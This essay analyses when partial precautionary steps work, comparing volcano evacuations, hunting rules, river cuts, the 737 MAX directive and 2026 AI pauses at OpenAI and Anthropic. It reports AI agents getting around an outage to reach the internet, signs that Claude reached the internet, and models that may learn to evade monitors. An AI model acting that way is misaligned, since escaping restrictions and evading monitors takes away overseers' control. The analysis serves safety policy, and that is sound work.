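| OpenAI, early July: repaired service | Agents' internet access, for about two days | An outage | Agents got around it | Very little before tests resumed | The break-in at Hugging Face |
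| OpenAI, after 20 July: partial pause | Some training and tests | A security alert | Yes, job by job | Isolation, monitoring, safety work | Better behaviour in a simulation, for which the pause may deserve little credit |
| Anthropic, from late July: partial pause | Hacking tests, some training | Signs that Claude had reached the internet | Mostly, by 31 August | Reviews of training tasks, a new classifier | Further, milder incidents disclosed in October |

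Six conditions help to explain why some of these steps worked better than others:

1. The step slows the danger itself.
2. It gains more time than the remaining work needs.
3. Somebody does that work.
4. People keep observing the danger.
5. The danger does not adapt to the step.
6. A trigger and an end date bind the decision-maker.

The mallard programme comes closest to meeting all six conditions, and OpenAI's repair in early July met none. The conditions come partly from these cases, so the cases illustrate them but cannot test them independently.

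### What the step slows

The condition should be that a partial step reduces the expected harm while it is in force, not that it slows the danger. Evacuating Pinatubo, the most successful case, did nothing to the magma, but it worked because the deadliest flows weakened with distance and people could get out of reach. Both evacuations and the duck seasons meet this condition.

The cuts on the Colorado bought only some time, because they were smaller than the shortfall. The FAA's directive hardly reduced the risk on each flight, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft. Restricting Mythos Preview and suspending Fable 5 hindered only attackers who had no other suitable model. The training pauses slowed work on the models that worried OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on other companies' models.

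A partial step can also remove a warning sign without fixing its cause. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service, the outage that had alerted staff ended, but the agents went back to the same impossible tasks. A repair like that can be worse than none, because it removes the only signal that was prompting people to investigate.

### The arithmetic of time bought

Suppose a danger doubles every d months and becomes intolerable at R times its present size. It reaches that size after log₂R doublings, so the time left is d × log₂R months. Halving the danger once adds one doubling, or d months, however large R is. Halving the growth rate makes every doubling take twice as long, which doubles the time left.

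One example of a current growth rate is that of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model may do a week's work harmlessly or do serious damage in a minute, so the rate is only an illustration and doesn't measure how fast danger is growing.

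If a danger did grow at that rate and the threshold were eight times the current level, three doublings would remain, or 10.8 months. Halving the level would add 3.6 months, for a total of 14.4. Halving the growth rate would add 10.8 months, for a total of 21.6.

| Distance to the threshold | Months left | Added by halving the level | Added by halving the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 10.8 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
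| 4 times | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Slowing a danger's growth therefore helps most when done early. Once the danger is above half the threshold, reducing its current level gains more time. By this reasoning, a government that expects trouble in a few years should focus mostly on slowing development, while one that expects it next month should first restrict what existing models can do.

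These gains assume that the slower growth lasts. Halving the growth rate for six months and then letting it recover gains only three months. A complete pause gains no more time than it lasts, and less if developers save up data or ideas and catch up afterwards. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two weeks of growth is an increase of about 9%, so a two-week pause like OpenAI's could have held back only that much even if it had stopped all progress.

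The growth rate may be better known than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put the 10.8 months between 9.7 and 11.9. But if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the threshold is a fixed task length, an error that large moves the date of reaching it by 4.3 months, which is more than a one-off halving would delay it.

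A constant growth rate is also an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of this acceleration. But if each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 8.8 months instead of 10.8.

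### Time gained and time needed

Whether a few extra months help depends on how long the remaining work will take. Suppose a safeguard needs 18 months but only 10.8 remain, so it would arrive 7.2 months late. Halving the level of the danger would still leave the safeguard 3.6 months late, while halving the danger's growth rate would allow it to be finished with 3.6 months to spare. Halving the level still helps by shortening the period of exposure, but another step has to follow it.

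At Pinatubo, all that remained was to move people, which took days, and the early evacuation circles gained just enough time to do it. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 during the 19-day suspension. The Fish and Wildlife Service normally gets a new duck count every year, and mallards can recover from one badly chosen hunting season.

The 737 MAX is the clearest failure here. The second crash came four months after the directive, and approved software arrived only after two years. The head start from Mythos Preview was long enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but too short for many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. On the Colorado River, the tiers gave the states more than enough time to negotiate, but not enough to build something like a pipeline from the Missouri River, which would take about 30 years.

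OpenAI's two-week pause was long enough to improve the isolation of its research systems. It was much too short to solve the harder problem of making sure models behave as intended, and the company did not present it as a solution.

### Who does the work

Extra time helps only if someone has a reason to use it, and that seems to depend on who bears the cost of the interim step. Anthropic was losing sales while Fable 5 was off, and it retrained its safeguards quickly. Boeing had less reason to hurry because it could keep delivering aircraft under the FAA's directive. On the Colorado River, the federal government paid for most of the extra water savings after 2021, which made temporary cuts easier to accept and may have made a permanent agreement less urgent.

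The open-source backlog is a different problem because the patches had to come from volunteers, who gained nothing from Anthropic's decision to withhold a model. Some of them asked for fewer reports. Pressure on Anthropic would not have given them more time to write patches, though more paid maintainers might have.

Cost is an imperfect guide, though. The MAX grounding was expensive for Boeing and still lasted 20 months, because the work was hard and the FAA checked it thoroughly.

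### Observing the danger

Scientists kept watching both volcanoes, and the managers of the ducks and the river had regular counts and measurements. The FAA had nothing comparable. It most needed to know how often crews would fail to handle a false MCAS activation, but it did not measure this during the four months, and the next clear evidence was a crash.

OpenAI resumed its tests in July without the monitors it used elsewhere, so no one saw the repair fail. Its later pause stopped some tests, which also removed a source of evidence.

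Even when a company observes its own models closely, outsiders may learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a regulator deciding when to end a slowdown would need more than those conclusions.

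### Dangers that adapt

AI agents and hackers can work around restrictions, whereas a volcano can't respond to an evacuation zone. OpenAI's agents found new routes to the internet within two days, and hackers who lose access to one model can switch to another. A model in training may also learn to evade its monitor.

A fixed step protects less over time against a danger that adapts to it. Suppose a new filter blocks 90% of attacks and loses half its effectiveness each month as attackers learn. It will block 45% after one month and about 11% after three. An official who still counts on 90% by then will overestimate the protection about eightfold. The official needs either a step that ends soon or one that staff keep updating.

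A lull is also weaker evidence of safety in an adaptive system than in a volcano. The scientists at Pinatubo distrusted a lull because magma can pause, but a lull in an adaptive system may also mean that it has found a route nobody is watching.

### Triggers and end dates

The rules in these cases made it hard for officials to avoid making a decision, though they did not guarantee a good one. The duck table requires the Service to choose every year. At Pinatubo, the alert levels set out when officials should act and how long they should wait before relaxing precautions. The tiers on the Colorado took effect at known lake levels, and because the old rules expired in 2026, the federal government had to act when the states had not agreed.

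The MAX directive, the order on Fable 5 and OpenAI's July repair had no such rules. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it restarted its paused work after setting the conditions itself and judging for itself whether they had been met.

A trigger can also be precise and have little effect. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works for METR but took no part in its assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But in February Anthropic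 dropped its general commitment to pause, so crossing the threshold need not slow anything down.

### Does a weak step drain support for a strong one?

Some critics fear that a mild measure makes people feel a problem is under control, so they stop asking for a stronger measure. If so, a partial step could do harm even when it reduces the danger a little. Most of the evidence comes from climate policy. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews several studies, including six experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019).

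In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined being policymakers. They read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a mild alternative, which would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Half could choose only the tax or nothing. The others could choose the tax, the green plan, both or neither, and they were less likely to support the tax even though they could have chosen both.

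Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the kind of mild measure and the order of the questions. The figures are the percentages of participants who supported the tax.

| Experiment | Tax alone, or asked about first | Mild measure also offered, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 800 people | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, stressing the tax's cost to households | 46% | 38% |
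| Another sample, stressing the tax's cost | 45% | 26% |
| Same sample, with an unrelated pension measure | 44% | 44% |
| Order of questions varied | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |
| Final experiment, after hearing how little the green plan does | 70% | 72% |

Each of the three smallest drops could be due to chance, but the results together point clearly to an effect. The unrelated pension measure suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The policy graduates' responses also matter because more than half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy.

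In the final experiment, some people learned that the green plan would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. They supported the tax as much as people who were asked about it first, and their support for the green plan did not fall significantly (79%, compared with 82%). So telling people that a step is weak may remove most of the harm without making the step unpopular. Telling them that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

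These were hypothetical choices made in a few minutes, and later results have been mixed. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues found in *Costly Distractions* that attention to individual behaviour undermined support for systemic reform. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes a similar risk that campaigns about personal behaviour alone can make people less willing to vote or protest over the climate.

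By contrast, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no detectable difference in support for government action between people who rated mostly or only lifestyle measures and people who rated mostly or only government policies. Their experiments included 303 people in Iran and more than 900 in Australia. The experiments extended the *Costly Distractions* work but did not repeat the choice between a tax and a green plan, so they don't refute the 2019 result. They suggest that merely thinking about small measures is not enough to reduce support for government action everywhere.

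Evidence from outside the laboratory is also fairly reassuring. Lyne (2026), in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, describes a survey that followed almost 2,800 Australians for four years. When people did more for the environment in their own lives, they became neither more nor less politically engaged the following year. In England, *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* found that people whose support for the bag charge grew also tended to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and excess packaging. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, found more support for higher carbon prices among Swiss voters who thought earlier climate measures had worked. The English and Swiss results are correlations, which may simply reflect that people who like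 one green policy tend to like others.

Voluntary action by companies is a closer parallel to the AI pauses. In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Other researchers repeated part of this work and found no effect in the full sample, and an effect of less than two points out of 100 among participants who passed a check that the experiment had worked as intended (*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

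A pause by two AI companies is therefore unlikely to damage public support for regulation much. A weak pledge signed by the whole industry would be more worrying. Raimi recommends presenting a small measure as a step towards a larger goal and stating accurately how much it achieves. The alert levels at Pinatubo did something close to this, because each came with a published list of the stronger levels above it.

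The most important failure with the 737 MAX was that the FAA treated the directive as adequate based on a guess about how pilots would respond. None of these studies tests that kind of failure, and the directive did not cause the public to lose interest in grounding the aircraft. A rule requiring the agency to test its guess might have corrected it, but better public communication would not have.

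### Restrictions that outlast their reason

The opposite worry is that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. In these cases, the formal restriction usually ended. Officials let people return to Guadeloupe, the FAA lifted the grounding, and the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

Changes made along the way, such as Fable 5's stricter classifier and OpenAI's permanent monitoring, lasted longer. Some may be worth keeping, but they were conditions for restarting something else, and nobody chose them by weighing their permanent drawbacks against their benefits.

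The risk that a step will become permanent can change which step is best. In the worked example at the start, a temporary stop was better than the partial step at every probability of danger, because after a false alarm the decision-maker recovered 18 of the 20 lost by stopping. If there is a 30% chance that nobody lifts the stop after a false alarm, the average loss from stopping in a false alarm rises from 2 to 7.4, and the partial step becomes the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 3% and 8%.

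An end date helps, but what happens on that date has to suit the case. If permission to fly the MAX had lapsed, the aircraft would have stayed on the ground until the FAA justified letting it fly. But people would return home to a volcano that might still erupt if their evacuation order lapsed automatically during a lull. Requiring officials to publish reasons each time they renew a protective restriction is safer than letting it expire on a fixed day. Officials would still have to justify keeping the restriction, and this approach would have suited the order on Fable 5.

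### How far the cases can be compared

The volcano cases have the clearest outcomes. Pinatubo erupted and La Soufrière did not produce a major eruption, and the response could not have influenced either volcano. Only the mallard programme has a long series of similar decisions with a measurement after each, but it produced only weak evidence about hunting because the hunting seasons hardly varied.

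The institutional cases are closer to AI in that the company with the best information also loses money if the findings are bad. The FAA relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS, and outsiders rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for most of what they know about the 2026 pauses. Aviation, however, had decades of accident records and a regulator that could ground every American MAX with one order, whereas no government can recall every copy of a downloaded AI model.

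Hindsight distorts all these comparisons. The chance of a second crash in those four months was about 1% by the FAA's own figures. Without that crash, the directive might now look like a cheap and sensible interim measure, although the assumption behind it would have been just as poor. If the magma under Pinatubo had stalled in May, people might remember that evacuation the way they remember Guadeloupe's. A fairer test of a step is what officials could have known and whether they tried to find out more.

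The AI cases are also only months old, and OpenAI took so many steps at once that their effects are hard to separate. These cases became well known because something went wrong or nearly did, so they cannot show how often partial steps succeed. A precaution that quietly prevented an incident would probably not be among them.

The lessons about decision-makers apply best to AI, and the timings apply worst. A missing trigger or an unfinished repair causes much the same trouble at an AI company as at an aviation regulator. But a week's warning was enough at Pinatubo because buses and lorries could move the people at risk in a few days, and nobody yet knows how much warning would be enough for a dangerous AI model.
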